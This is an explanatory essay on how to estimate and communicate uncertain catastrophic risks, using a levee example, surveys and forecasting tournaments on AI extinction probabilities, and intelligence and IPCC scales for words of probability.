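# Communicating uncertain catastrophic risks to decision-makers, and weighing them against certain costs

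## What does it mean to weigh a possible catastrophe against a certain cost?

Some precautions cost money every year and protect against a disaster that may never come. Governments face this choice with floods, epidemics and climate change, and engineers face it when they decide whether a spacecraft is fit to launch. More recently, technology companies and politicians have faced it with artificial intelligence (AI), which some leading researchers think could cause a catastrophe as large as human extinction. Psychologists, economists and political scientists have studied how to explain such risks to decision-makers, and why they often decline to pay for precautions. A river that floods is an easier first example than AI, because there is no record of past AI catastrophes.

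Suppose a town has a 1% chance each year of a flood that would do $300 million of damage. For $1 million a year, it can build and maintain a levee, an embankment that holds the river back. The levee would cut the yearly chance of such a flood to 0.2%. Should the town pay for it?

The usual method is to multiply the size of the loss by its probability, which gives the expected loss. Without the levee, it is 1% of $300 million, or $3 million a year. With the levee, it is 0.2% of $300 million, or $600,000 a year. The levee therefore saves an expected $2.4 million a year and costs $1 million a year, which leaves the town $1.4 million a year better off on average.

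No actual year matches that average, though. The levee makes a difference only in the years when it prevents a flood, about one in 125 (0.8%). In the other 124, the town pays $1 million and gets no benefit. Over 125 years, it spends $125 million to prevent, on average, one $300 million flood. The levee is worth its cost, but few of the people who pay for it will live to see it prevent a flood.

The $1 million is the certain cost, meaning a cost that people treat as sure to follow from acting. Nobody doubts that acting will cost something, but the amount is often itself a forecast, because construction budgets overrun and the cost of a safety law depends on how companies respond to it.

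American flood planners work this way. According to the US National Academies, federal guidelines make expected annual damage the primary criterion for choosing among flood projects. GAO, the agency that audits the federal government for Congress, reviewed eight flood studies by the Army Corps of Engineers and found that the Corps typically recommended the plan with the greatest net benefit, meaning the savings minus the cost. It made exceptions, some because local sponsors preferred another design. So officials consider other factors even for floods, where these calculations are about as reliable as they get.

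### When there is no flood record

The arithmetic works well for rivers because people have measured them. Hydrologists need ten or more years of data to estimate how often a flood of a given size will come, and they can be more confident with thirty years of data than with ten, according to the US Geological Survey's *Water Questions & Answers*. The 1% is an estimate based on recorded floods.

For a catastrophe that has never happened there is nothing to count. What people offer instead is a credence: a probability that expresses how strongly someone believes a thing, as opposed to a measured frequency. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* gives the example of a person who is 80% confident in some possibility and so has a credence of 0.8 in it. One way to make the number concrete is to think of a bet. Someone whose credence in a flood is 0.01 should be willing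 to pay $1 for a ticket that pays $100 if the flood comes. (The test is imperfect, since a person who hates betting may refuse a ticket that she thinks is cheap.)

A person's credences that an event will and will not happen should add up to one. A man with a credence of 0.75 that a flood will come and 0.30 that it will not would pay $75 for a ticket that pays $100 if the flood comes, and $30 for a ticket that pays $100 if it doesn't. Exactly one ticket will pay out, so he loses $5 either way. This kind of consistency is a weak demand, but one school of philosophers thinks it is the only one. On their view, two people can start from wildly different credences without either having made a mistake. Their opponents add a rule, which has long been controversial, that people should spread their credence evenly over the possibilities unless they have a reason to favour one.

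Expected loss can be calculated from a credence, or degree of belief, as easily as from an observed frequency, and the result looks just as exact. *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (Lohn, 2026) illustrates the difference with a six-sided die. You have seen three faces, one with a star and two blank. The chance of rolling a star is one in three if the hidden faces resemble the ones you have seen, and one in six if the star you saw is the only one. It could be as high as four in six, because you have ruled out only two faces. The roll is random, but most of the spread between these estimates comes from ignorance about the die. Hydrologists have much less of this ignorance about rivers because they have decades of records. Lohn argues that ignorance is by far the larger part of the uncertainty about AI catastrophe.

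Experts therefore disagree widely. In one study that Lohn cites, a group of sceptics gave a probability of 0.001 for an existential catastrophe from AI, and a group of concerned forecasters gave 0.25. Such a figure is popularly called p(doom), a person's credence that AI will cause human extinction or a comparable catastrophe. A 250-fold gap like this would change the decision about the levee. If one hydrologist estimates the risk at 1% a year and another estimates it at 250 times less, the expected annual loss without the levee is $3 million by the first estimate and $12,000 by the second. The levee is a bargain if the first is right and a waste of money if the second is, and the town can't use the formula to determine which estimate is right.

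It may not be clear what such experts disagree about. Lohn shows that both groups could, mathematically, see the same weak evidence for a catastrophe. The sceptics' figure would be low because they think they also have strong evidence against one, and the concerned group's figure would be high because they think hardly anyone has much evidence either way. He therefore suggests that policymakers keep asking experts for a probability, but also ask how strong the evidence is that the catastrophe will happen and how strong the evidence is that it will not.

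After a flood, a town can rebuild, and hydrologists can use the flood to improve their estimates. A government with hundreds of rivers can also expect its good and bad luck to roughly even out, which is largely why expected loss is a sensible guide for it. Human extinction would happen only once, with no later events to balance the loss and nobody left to correct the estimate. Some people conclude that an irreversible loss deserves more weight than its expected size suggests. Others worry that once a loss is big enough, any invented probability, however tiny, will justify any expense. How one settles this disagreement heavily affects the break-even probability, which is how likely a catastrophe has to be for a precaution to be exactly worth its cost.

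Deep uncertainty exists when informed people cannot agree on the probabilities, or on the model that would yield them. RAND's *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty* also counts disagreement about how to value the outcomes, but values are better kept separate from facts here because the two give people different reasons for refusing a precaution. Deep uncertainty also arises in matters more ordinary than AI. The passenger forecasts for the Channel Tunnel looked respectable, but most left out competition from low-cost airlines and price changes by ferry companies. Twenty years after it opened in 1994, the tunnel still had not carried the number of passengers they predicted.

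*AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* argues that AI extinction is so unlike anything in the past that numerical estimates lack the justification that legitimate policymaking needs. Lempert (2025), in *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty and the Great Acceleration*, argues more broadly that relying on predictions in such conditions can often undermine trust and hinder good decisions. Climate researchers have had a similar debate for years, and the standard reply there is that if experts refuse to give probabilities, people who know less will supply their own. This reply has some force, because the town must either build the levee or leave it unbuilt, and either choice makes sense only given some view of how likely the flood is. But this shows only that a decision-maker cannot avoid having a credence, not that anyone's credence is good.

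### The same facts in different words

Even when everyone accepts the numbers, the way they are worded can affect the decision. A mayor who wants the levee can truthfully say that it cuts the risk of a flood by 80%. Her opponent can say, just as truthfully, that it costs a million dollars a year to raise the chance of a dry year from 99% to 99.8%. If the town would vote differently after one speech than after the other, that is a framing effect, a change in judgement caused by wording when the information stays the same.

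In a classic experiment reported in *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*, Tversky and Kahneman (1981) asked students to imagine a disease that would kill 600 people. One group chose between saving 200 people for certain and a one-in-three chance of saving all 600, and 72% chose the certain option. A second group chose between the same options described in terms of deaths, with either 400 people dying for certain or a one-in-three chance that nobody would die and a two-in-three chance that all 600 would. Only 22% of this group chose the certain option.

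In this experiment, "200 people will be saved" leaves out what happens to the other 400, so a reader might take it to mean at least 200. DeKay (2026) tested whether this matters in *Risky-choice framing effects persist when option descriptions are matched and complete*, using four scenarios, including a disease and a wildfire, with 1,697 American adults. With the traditional wording, people chose the gamble 24% of the time when the outcomes were described as gains and 48% when they were described as losses. When both options spelled out the good and bad outcomes in full, the figures were 25% and 35%. The missing information therefore seems to account for more than half of the effect, but a gap of ten percentage points remains. That gap is much smaller than the original result, but it is enough to decide a close vote. The two options in these problems are also equally good on average, so wording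 has more room to matter than it would if one option were plainly better.

### Who decides and who pays

In the levee story one town makes the decision, pays the bill and suffers the flood. With AI, different groups do these things.

The companies that develop AI decide whether to train a more capable model, how long to test it, and when to release it. If they choose caution, they are the first to bear the burden, because they spend staff and computing time, delay revenue, and lose ground to any rival that does not wait. The harm from a catastrophe would fall mostly on other people, which makes it largely what economists call an externality, a cost that someone's action imposes on others. In May 2023, company heads including Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind signed a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside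 pandemics and nuclear war (Center for AI Safety, *AI Extinction Statement Press Release*, 2023). DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023) reported that the organisers kept the statement succinct because people can find it difficult to voice concern about the most severe risks. Its brevity also meant that the signatories did not commit to any particular probability or expense.

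Legislators mostly spend other people's money. They can require safety tests, make companies liable for harm, or fund a regulator. Companies then pay to comply and pass some of the cost on to their customers, while taxpayers pay for the inspectors. The legislator herself spends time and risks her political standing. Voters may blame her for jobs lost because of a rule or for a disaster she passed no rule to prevent, and the blame for lost jobs is likely to come sooner.

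Almost no member of the public decides alone how to handle a catastrophic risk. People vote, choose what to buy, and answer polls. Yet the public would bear nearly all of the loss in a catastrophe, and it also bears much of the cost of preventing one. Some of that cost is visible, such as higher prices, but some is hidden. If caution delays AI research that would have produced a new drug, most of the patients who needed the drug will never know that the delay affected them.

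### Three reasons for doing nothing

Suppose the town council votes against the levee. People who think this was foolish tend to offer several explanations together, and these explanations require different remedies.

The councillors may misunderstand the risk. USGS points out that a flood with a 1% yearly chance is equally likely every year, and that two can happen in the same year. Over thirty years, the chance of at least one is about 26%. But hydrologists call this a "100-year flood", which makes it sound as though a town that had one recently is safe for the next century. If the councillors voted as they did because of this misunderstanding, a clear explanation should change some votes.

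They may instead understand the risk but value it differently. A million dollars a year might keep a clinic open, and a poor town can reasonably prefer treating people who are ill now to protecting against damage that probably won't occur for decades. An expert would have no error to correct, so people who want the levee have to argue about what matters, and the town may still reasonably reject it.

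The last possibility is that the councillors understand the risk and would personally like the levee, but have something to gain by voting against it. A councillor with a four-year term who backs the levee will certainly have spent $4 million of her voters' taxes by the next election, and the chance that the levee will have stopped a flood by then is about 3%. Better leaflets about flooding won't change her vote, because she already understands the risk, but a state subsidy might, because it would shift some of the cost away from her voters.

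None of these councils builds a levee, so they look the same from outside. Surveys don't separate them cleanly either. If a group's answers change with the wording of the question, its answer to any one wording is weak evidence of what its members value.

It is harder to tell whether someone has misunderstood the risk from AI, because there is no agreed figure to misunderstand, as there is for the river. A legislator who puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 0.001 disagrees with the figure of 0.25, as some experts do, rather than misreading it. The company heads who signed the 2023 statement had been told about the risk, so ignorance of it can't explain any failure to act since. Having signed, they may still value the benefits of AI more than their critics do, or be responding to competition and money. They may also sincerely believe that the world is safer with a careful company in the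 lead than with a careless one.

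## Where do the probability estimates come from, and how far can they be relied on?

Every published probability of an AI catastrophe is based on someone's judgement. Researchers collect these judgements by surveying AI specialists, having forecasters debate each other, or questioning experts anonymously over several rounds. Others break the catastrophe into steps, guess the probability of each, and multiply the results. The estimates range from one in 30 million to 70%. Some of that range reflects real disagreement about AI, but a lot of it depends on who answered and how the question was framed.

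### Surveys of AI researchers

The simplest method is to survey researchers, as the research group AI Impacts did in 2023 with thousands of people who had published work on AI. It asked for the chance that AI would cause human extinction, or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power, within a hundred years. The median answer was 5%, meaning that half of the respondents gave 5% or less, but the mean was 14.4%, so the upper half must have averaged about 24% or more. A newspaper could truthfully report either that the typical researcher puts the risk at one in twenty or that researchers on average put it at one in seven. The answers are also three years old and predate most of the AI systems now in use, so they are better treated as a record of opinion in 2023 than as current opinion.

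Most researchers who are sent such a survey don't reply. AI Impacts, for example, got replies from 17% of those it contacted for its 2022 survey. If worried researchers are more likely to reply, the results overstate how concerned the field is, but nobody can tell by how much without knowing what those who didn't reply think.

Selection bias is worse when a survey is taken at an event that attracts people who are already worried. In *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk, AGI timelines*, 59 people who attended a 2026 summit on existential security gave a median of 25% for human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100. One commenter pointed out that "AI ethicists" are unlikely to attend such a summit. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a median of 70% among 89 people at Harvard who had just heard a talk and discussion about the book *If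 Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Their estimates were also conditional on AI development continuing unimpeded. The 70% figure describes that audience on that evening, and it would be a mistake to quote it as expert opinion.

### Tournaments and panels

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which brought together specialists and superforecasters, people with unusually good records of predicting events such as elections and wars. Participants explained their estimates and could earn money by persuading others. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that four months of discussion did not materially change either group's estimates.

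The median probability of human extinction from AI by 2100 was 3% among the AI experts and 0.38% among the superforecasters. Estimates within each group differed by more than the gap between these medians. A quarter of the AI experts gave 12% or more, and another quarter gave 0.25% or less. A comment on *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk, AGI timelines* combines the specialists and superforecasters, leaving out seven participants, and puts the 5th percentile at about one in a million and the 95th at 37%. Only 29 AI experts answered the question, so recruiting a few different people could have shifted their median.

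The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) then recruited 11 sceptics and 11 concerned people because they disagreed strongly, and had them spend two months working together to find out why. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* reports that the concerned group afterwards put the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20% and the sceptics put it at 0.12%, close to the pair of figures that Lohn cites. The gap is large partly because FRI chose people who disagreed, but it is more telling that the gap survived the collaboration.

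FRI now also runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which puts new questions to its members over three years. In May and June 2026 it asked about a catastrophe caused by AI in which more than 10% of the people alive die within five years. The panel answered once for a world of slow progress, where AI remains a capable assistant to human workers, and once for a world of rapid progress, where by 2030 AI can match or surpass the best humans at cognitive and physical tasks. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) gives these medians for the experts:

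| AI progress to 2030 | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

A single blended figure would mix disagreement about how fast AI will improve with disagreement about how dangerous it would then be. With the table, a reader can wait and see which row applies. The medians still hide a lot of variation. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Karger, Murphy and colleagues, 2025) found that, across all the panel's forecasts, about half of the variation came from disagreement between experts and the other half from each expert's own uncertainty.

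Survey answers can also be misreported. The Forecasting Research Institute had to correct *Introducing LEAP*, which had reported the answers to a question about the share of panellists as though they were a probability.

### The Delphi study of 272 experts

In a Delphi study, experts answer anonymously, read everyone's figures and reasons, and may then revise their answers. This lets them learn from one another without having to defer to a famous colleague. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a Delphi study of 272 experts from 37 countries, run in three rounds between September and November 2025. For each AI risk they knew about, the experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic. For 18 of the 24 risks, their average estimate of the chance of a catastrophic outcome by 2030 was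 more than 10%, assuming organisations and governments carry on as they are.

The definition of a catastrophic outcome was much broader than mass death. An outcome counted if it killed more than a million people, cost more than $100 billion, or did civilisation-scale damage to things like democracy and privacy. An expert who expected AI to help fraudsters steal more than $100 billion, without killing anyone, would have put that at the same level as an epidemic that killed more than a million people.

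The financial threshold is also much closer to current levels of harm than the other two. According to the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), the FBI received reports of nearly $21 billion in losses from cyber-enabled crime in 2025, and five such years would total more than $100 billion. AI is to blame for only some of those losses, though, and the experts may not have added the years together. Saeri and colleagues originally set the threshold at $10 billion, but raised it because some of the risks already do more damage than that each year. FRI asked its panel about an event with the same $100 billion threshold, but paired it with at least 50 deaths instead of a million. The median expert gave that event a 62% chance by 2050.

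The highest figure in the Delphi study was 21.5%, for AI systems with dangerous capabilities such as deception or weapons design. The panel's estimate for 2030 in the table above is at most 1%, but that is for the deaths of more than 800 million people, so the two figures do not necessarily conflict. The 18 risks of over 10% do not make at least one catastrophe nearly certain, because the same event could count under several headings, and the experts did not estimate the combined chance.

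The sample also has weaknesses. Of the 826 people whose invitations the researchers could track, 163 (20%) completed the survey. The rest of the panel came through professional networks and a public self-nomination form. Between 34 and 163 people rated each risk. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that volunteers may be more worried than their peers, and that rating only their own subject may have made this worse. When all the experts instead chose their three greatest concerns from the whole list, overreliance on AI ranked eighth, although it ranked twentieth for severity.

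Experts also gave a second set of estimates for a world in which governments and organisations make "pragmatic and cost-effective efforts", and the figure for dangerous capabilities fell from 21.5% to 12%. That reduction matters more to a legislator than the headline figure, just as the case for the levee rested on how far it would lower the risk of a flood. But the researchers deliberately kept the description of these efforts short, and each of the 272 experts had to imagine what they would be. Nobody can work out what the efforts would cost, because the experts imagined different ones.

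### Multiplying the steps

Another way to estimate the probability of a catastrophe is to list the events that must all happen for it to occur, estimate the probability of each given the earlier ones, and multiply these probabilities together. Joseph Carlsmith's 2021 model has six such steps and gave a probability of about 5% for a catastrophe by 2070. Carlsmith later raised this to about 10%.

Multiplying the probabilities of several steps has an odd effect when those probabilities are uncertain. Suppose a catastrophe requires all of six steps, and you think each step is equally likely to have a probability of 20% or 80%. Your average for each step is 50%. If your uncertainty about each step is independent of your uncertainty about the others, your mean estimate for the catastrophe is 0.5⁶, or about 1.6%.

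Your median is much lower than your mean. If three steps are at 80% and three at 20%, the product is 0.4%, and about two-thirds of the possible combinations give that or less. The mean is about four times as high because a few combinations give much higher probabilities. When all six steps are at 80%, the product is 26%. Only about one combination in nine has five or six steps at 80%, but those combinations account for about two-thirds of the mean.

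Someone who says 0.4% and someone who says 1.6% may believe exactly the same things, with the first reporting the median and the second the mean. The median is the right figure for judging whether we probably live in a fairly safe world. The mean is the right figure for calculating expected loss, because the dangerous combinations account for most of the expected harm.

The result changes again if the steps are connected. Suppose whatever makes one step likely makes all of them likely, so that either all six have a probability of 80% or all six have a probability of 20%. Your average for each step is still 50%, but your mean probability for the catastrophe is now 13%, eight times the previous figure.

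titotal, in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, gives a real example of this. In 2015 the forecaster Nate Silver gave Donald Trump a 2% chance of winning the Republican nomination. He had assumed a 50% chance of surviving each of six stages and multiplied them. Trump won, and the likeliest mistake is that Silver treated the stages as separate, when a candidate who survives the early ones has shown that he may well survive the later ones. Splitting a catastrophe into steps is still useful, since it shows two people which step they disagree about. But the final figure depends heavily on how the steps are connected, and people usually have even less evidence about that than about the steps themselves.

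### Percentages and odds

The most worrying evidence about these estimates comes from a survey of the public that FRI ran alongside the tournament. FRI asked 912 college graduates for the probability that humanity would go extinct by 2100, and the median answer was 5% for extinction from any cause and 2% for extinction caused by AI. In a follow-up survey, FRI gave people from the same sample examples of unlikely events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and then asked them to answer in the form "1 in X". The median fell to 1 in 15 million for extinction from any cause and 1 in 30 million for extinction caused by AI.

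The AI figure is 600,000 times smaller than before. FRI changed both the format and the examples, so these results can't show how much each contributed. titotal attributes the drop to anchoring, the tendency of uncertain people to stay close to the first number that comes to mind. The lightning example may have pulled people towards tiny numbers, but the earlier percentage format may have pulled them towards larger ones, since people rarely use percentages below 1% in daily life. The survey doesn't show which answer was nearer the truth, or whether most respondents had a stable belief at all.

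An FRI employee, commenting in a personal capacity on *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, was surprised by the size of the effect but thought it had probably influenced the tournament less, because the experts mostly had views already and superforecasters are used to converting odds into probabilities. This opinion is plausible, but to test it FRI would have had to give some of the experts the "1-in-X" question.

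Modesty can distort an estimate too. titotal imagines a man who knows nothing about volcanoes and, to avoid sounding overconfident, gives the Yellowstone supervolcano a 5% chance of a giant eruption in the next 50 years. The scientific estimate is about 1 in 14,000. The man's ignorance was no reason to think an eruption that likely.

### What people mean by p(doom)

When someone gives a p(doom), it is often unclear which probability they mean. According to *There's a new chart template that is better than "P(doom)"*, some people mean the chance that AI ever kills everyone, while others mean the chance within a particular period. Someone could consistently give a low figure for 2030 and a high one for 2100 because she thinks today's methods will not lead to very powerful AI but later methods will produce AI that is hard to control. Some people also assume that human-level AI arrives, while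 others include the chance that it never does. If its arrival has a 50% chance, this difference alone makes the first figure twice the second.

The hardest thing to estimate is how people will respond to the risk. A forecaster may give a low p(doom) because they expect governments to act in time. If legislators then treat that low number as a reason not to act, the assumption behind it no longer holds. A reader commenting on *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* points out that asteroids don't raise this difficulty, because we can calculate how often they would hit the Earth if nobody tried to deflect them. AI has no such baseline, since companies work on making their systems controllable regardless of catastrophic risk. Their customers want products that follow instructions, so it is hard to say what "doing nothing" would mean.

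Forecasters can in principle fix these ambiguities by naming the event, the date and the policy they are assuming, as FRI and the Delphi researchers at least partly did. That makes the estimates comparable, but it doesn't make them accurate.

### Should these numbers guide policy?

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who wrote that essay, think the estimates should not guide policy at all. They say a forecaster has only a few ways to convince a sceptic, and that all of them fail here.

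A forecaster can estimate a risk from past cases, as an insurer does with car accidents. For AI, people have used the extinction of animal species and the industrial revolution as comparisons, but neither shows whether anyone will build an AI that escapes human control. Even plentiful records may not include events as extreme as the one being estimated. For example, titotal extends the trend in data on 13,000 terrorist attacks to an attack that kills everyone, and gets a chance of 3 in a billion over 50 years. But a slight bend in the trend line could make that estimate a thousand times smaller.

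An analyst can also use a theory to estimate a probability. Astronomers have seen thousands of small asteroid impacts and understand how size relates to frequency, so they can estimate how often a huge one will hit. Nobody has a comparable theory of how technology and governments behave.

That leaves her own judgement, which she might defend by pointing to her past successes. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that we can't tell from a track record whether someone exaggerates rare dangers. They imagine one forecaster who always knows the true probability, and another who also knows it but never says less than 1%. Telling from their scores which is better would take about a hundred million forecasts under one common scoring rule and about a trillion under another. Some scoring rules also impose an unlimited penalty on a forecaster who says something is impossible if it then happens, so she has a reason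 to err on the high side. And people who think AI could end the world are more likely to take up AI safety or forecasting.

Finally, they argue that a government that imposes large costs has to justify them to citizens who reasonably disagree, and that a forecaster's hunch can't do that. They therefore want governments to reject restrictions on AI development and choose policies that make sense across a range of risks and do some good even if the risk is negligible.

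Defenders of forecasting reply that a government can't decide without relying on some probability. In the levee example, a council that rejected the levee purely on cost would be acting as though it would stop a $300 million flood less than once in 300 years. Stating the probability at least lets other people challenge it. Forecasters have also done well on some events that looked unprecedented at the time. On 11 February 2022, the community forecast on the website Metaculus put the chance of a Russian invasion of Ukraine at 70%, two days after Al Jazeera published an article saying Russia would not invade. The invasion began on 24 February.

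The point about openness is sound, since a vague word like "negligible" still expresses a judgement but hides it. The Ukraine example helps less, because forecasters had many earlier wars to learn from and everyone knew the answer within two weeks. Forecasts of AI extinction have neither advantage, so the example does not answer this part of Narayanan and Kapoor's case.

They do think forecasters can usefully predict milestones in AI, because those predictions can be checked. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, for example, the median expert expects that by the end of 2026 the best AI will complete software tasks that take a human expert 3.4 hours, succeeding four times out of five. Anyone will be able to check that forecast in January. People who keep getting such questions right deserve some trust on how fast AI is improving,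 but less on whether it will remain under control.

The other reply, which another reader made under the essay, is that the uncertainty applies to both sides of the argument. If nobody can estimate the risk, how can Narayanan and Kapoor know that restricting AI development is unnecessary, or that it would probably increase the risk, as they also claim? That claim is also a forecast about an unprecedented technology, and it needs the same kind of support that they say is missing. They answer that the burden of proof lies with whoever wants to restrict other people's freedom. This is a respectable political principle, but it doesn't follow from the unreliability of the numbers. Someone could just as well hold that the burden lies with a company that exposes the public to a danger it can't measure.

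The objection shows that not knowing the probability is no reason to reject restrictions, but that doesn't make it a reason to impose them. The same reader suggested that a good policy should also help if the risk turns out to be high. Requiring companies to report serious accidents might pass both tests, since it is fairly cheap and would be useful either way. Banning the open release of powerful AI models is a harder case. It would impose immediate losses on companies and researchers who had done no harm, and whether that is worthwhile depends heavily on a probability that one quarter of the tournament's AI experts put at 12% or more and another quarter put at 0.25% or less.

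## Should the estimate be given as a number, a word or a range?

Many advisers who have settled on a probability would rather express it in words than as a number. Psychologists call words and phrases such as "unlikely" or "a small chance" verbal probabilities. They feel natural and don't imply more precision than the adviser has. But two people can agree on a word, mean very different probabilities by it, and may never find out.

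### A "serious possibility"

In March 1951, American intelligence officials told their government that a Soviet-bloc attack on Yugoslavia that year "should be considered a serious possibility". A few days later, the head of the State Department's planning staff asked one of them, Sherman Kent, what odds they had in mind. Kent recalls in his 1964 essay *Words of Estimative Probability* that he answered about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack. This jolted the planning chief, because he and his staff had taken the phrase to mean much lower odds.

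Kent then asked his colleagues on the board that had approved the wording what odds they had in mind. The lowest answer was about 20 to 80 and the highest was 80 to 20. They had all worked on the sentence and agreed to it, although some thought an invasion improbable and others expected one.

David Wark, in *The Definition of Some Estimative Expressions*, surveyed 240 intelligence analysts and 63 policy officers to see which phrases had an agreed meaning. A phrase passed if at least 70% of people gave a figure within ten percentage points of the most common answer. "Probably" passed, with 90% of the analysts within ten points of 75%, but "serious possibility" failed, with only 49% of them that close to the most common answer. The policy officers also tended to give lower figures than the analysts, so they could read a warning as less likely than the analyst meant.

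Some words therefore work fairly well for everyday forecasts, but they work less well for catastrophes, where people usually argue about small probabilities. "Some slight chance" passed Wark's test, with an agreed meaning of 0% to 20%. In the Forecasting Research Institute's collaboration, the sceptics' estimate was 0.12% and the concerned group's was 20%. Both groups could have written "some slight chance" in a joint report, and a legislator reading it would not have known that they disagreed.

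### The official scales

Kent's remedy was a chart with five bands, from "almost certain" (about 93%) down to "almost certainly not" (about 7%). He wanted to keep "possible" for things that might happen but whose odds nobody could estimate, and to ban writers from putting "serious" or any other adjective in front of it. Some of his colleagues, whom he called the "poets", thought his system gave language a false precision. He eventually gave up hope of printing the chart in every estimate.

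The idea returned after two intelligence failures, the attacks of September 2001 and a flawed 2002 estimate of Iraq's weapons. According to the National Intelligence University, these failures prompted Congress to demand, in 2004, regular checks on how intelligence agencies express uncertainty. A common standard followed in 2007. The American bands below come from a later version, *Analytic Standards* (2015), which the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) issued for all US intelligence agencies. The British bands come from the UK government's *Explaining Uncertainty in UK Intelligence Assessment* (2025). The third set is from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that assesses climate research, and appears in Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues' *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report* (2010).

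| US intelligence | UK intelligence | IPCC |
|---|---|---|
| Almost no chance: 1–5% | Remote chance: up to 5% | Exceptionally unlikely: 0–1% |
| Very unlikely: 5–20% | Highly unlikely: 10–20% | Very unlikely: 0–10% |
| Unlikely: 20–45% | Unlikely: 25–35% | Unlikely: 0–33% |
| Roughly even chance: 45–55% | Realistic possibility: 40–50% | About as likely as not: 33–66% |
| Likely: 55–80% | Likely: 55–75% | Likely: 66–100% |
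| Very likely: 80–95% | Highly likely: 80–90% | Very likely: 90–100% |
| Almost certain: 95–99% | Almost certain: 95–100% | Virtually certain: 99–100% |

A scale helps only readers who know which one the writer is using. A 40% chance is "unlikely" in Washington, a "realistic possibility" in London and "about as likely as not" at the IPCC. Writers also don't always follow their own scale. An analyst who has written and edited thousands of American assessments says in The Cipher Brief that only a tiny percentage of them used the official framework. That is one person's experience, but it fits Kent's account of how much his colleagues resisted the idea of a scale.

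All three scales are also coarse at the bottom, where most estimates of catastrophic risk lie. The IPCC's "exceptionally unlikely" covers both a 0.9% chance and a one-in-a-million chance. For the $300 million flood, the first means an expected loss of $2.7 million a year and the second means $300, so a town given only the term could not judge whether a levee was worth building. The American scale has no term for anything below 1%. It would also label the AI experts' median estimate of 3% for human extinction "almost no chance", which could lead readers to dismiss a one-in-33 chance that everyone dies. Kent similarly warned that calling an important 30% chance "improbable" would sound more dismissive than the writer intended.

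The British government uses words because it thinks a figure such as 55% looks too precise when analysts have mostly not worked from quantitative data. This is a fair worry about AI too. But a rounded number or a range can also convey imprecision, and it leaves the reader less to guess. In its instructions, the IPCC prefers a range such as 90–95% to any of the words when there is enough information to give one.

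### What readers make of the words

Even readers who can look up the scale often misread the words. Budescu, Broomell and Por (2009), in *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel*, tested this with 223 volunteers at the University of Illinois, about 60% of them students. Each volunteer read 13 sentences based on the IPCC's 2007 report and gave, for each one, the lowest, highest and most likely probability that the report's authors could have meant.

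The researchers divided the volunteers into four groups. One got no help. Another could click a button at any time to open the IPCC's table of meanings. The other two saw a numerical range beside each probability word: one group saw the IPCC's range, and the other saw a narrower one.

Without help, only 3% of people gave a range for "very likely" that fell wholly within the IPCC's band of 90% or more. With the table a click away, 6% did. For "very unlikely", about half of each group gave a range wholly outside the band. Fitting a whole range inside the band is a strict test, since the band is only ten points wide, but people's best guesses were also too close to the middle of the scale. They took "very likely" to mean less likely than the IPCC intended, and "very unlikely" to mean more likely.

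Clumsy wording is probably not the main explanation for these results, because the researchers found no systematic differences between sentences that used the same word. Some of the sentences were confusing, however. The researchers had reworded them to get enough examples of "unlikely", which produced claims such as that it is very unlikely that heatwaves "will not continue to become more frequent".

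Printing the range beside the word worked better than offering the table. Budescu, Por and colleagues repeated the comparison in *The interpretation of IPCC probabilistic statements around the world*, with 25 samples in 24 countries and 17 languages. People again read the words as closer to 50% than the IPCC intended, and the printed ranges again reduced the gap. One plausible reason the printed range works better than the table is that readers who think they already know what "likely" means have no reason to open a table, but can hardly avoid seeing a number in the same sentence.

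IPCC authors disagreed about whether to change anything. Verma, Howgego and Padma quote one who thought the panel should consider the study carefully, and another, N. H. Ravindranath, who saw no need for change because policymakers from 195 countries had understood the current terms and raised no serious objection. The lack of objections is weak evidence that policymakers understood the terms, because the planning chief in 1951 didn't object to "serious possibility" either, and he discovered the misunderstanding only when he happened to ask Kent about it.

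This kind of misreading makes the danger seem smaller when it affects climate findings that scientists consider very likely, but it could make the danger of a rare catastrophe seem larger. A reader who takes "exceptionally unlikely" to mean 10%, when the writer meant 0.1%, will overestimate the expected loss a hundredfold. So people who worry that the public underrates AI risk have a reason to give the estimate as a number, and so do people who worry that the public overrates it.

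### When the event is severe

The same word can also suggest a different probability when the outcome is worse. Anthony Patt and Daniel Schrag tested this in 2003 by giving students forecasts of either a hurricane or snow flurries. Budescu and colleagues summarise the results as showing that writers and readers attached different probabilities to the same words, and that both shifted with the severity of the event. Patt and Schrag favoured the explanation that speakers choose stronger words for worse events, and that listeners expect this and infer a lower probability. If a panel uses "likely" for the same probability whether it is describing a hurricane or flurries, its readers may therefore underestimate the chance of the hurricane.

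But hurricanes are also much rarer than snow flurries, and a reader may give the hurricane a lower figure for that reason alone. In experiments published in 2011, Adam Harris and Adam Corner controlled for how common the events were and found that people took the same phrase to mean a higher probability when the outcome was more severe. It is safer to conclude that severity affects how people read these words, but in a direction that depends on the case. In its instructions to authors, the IPCC likewise warns that readers may adjust the meaning of a word to suit the size of the consequences, but it doesn't specify the direction.

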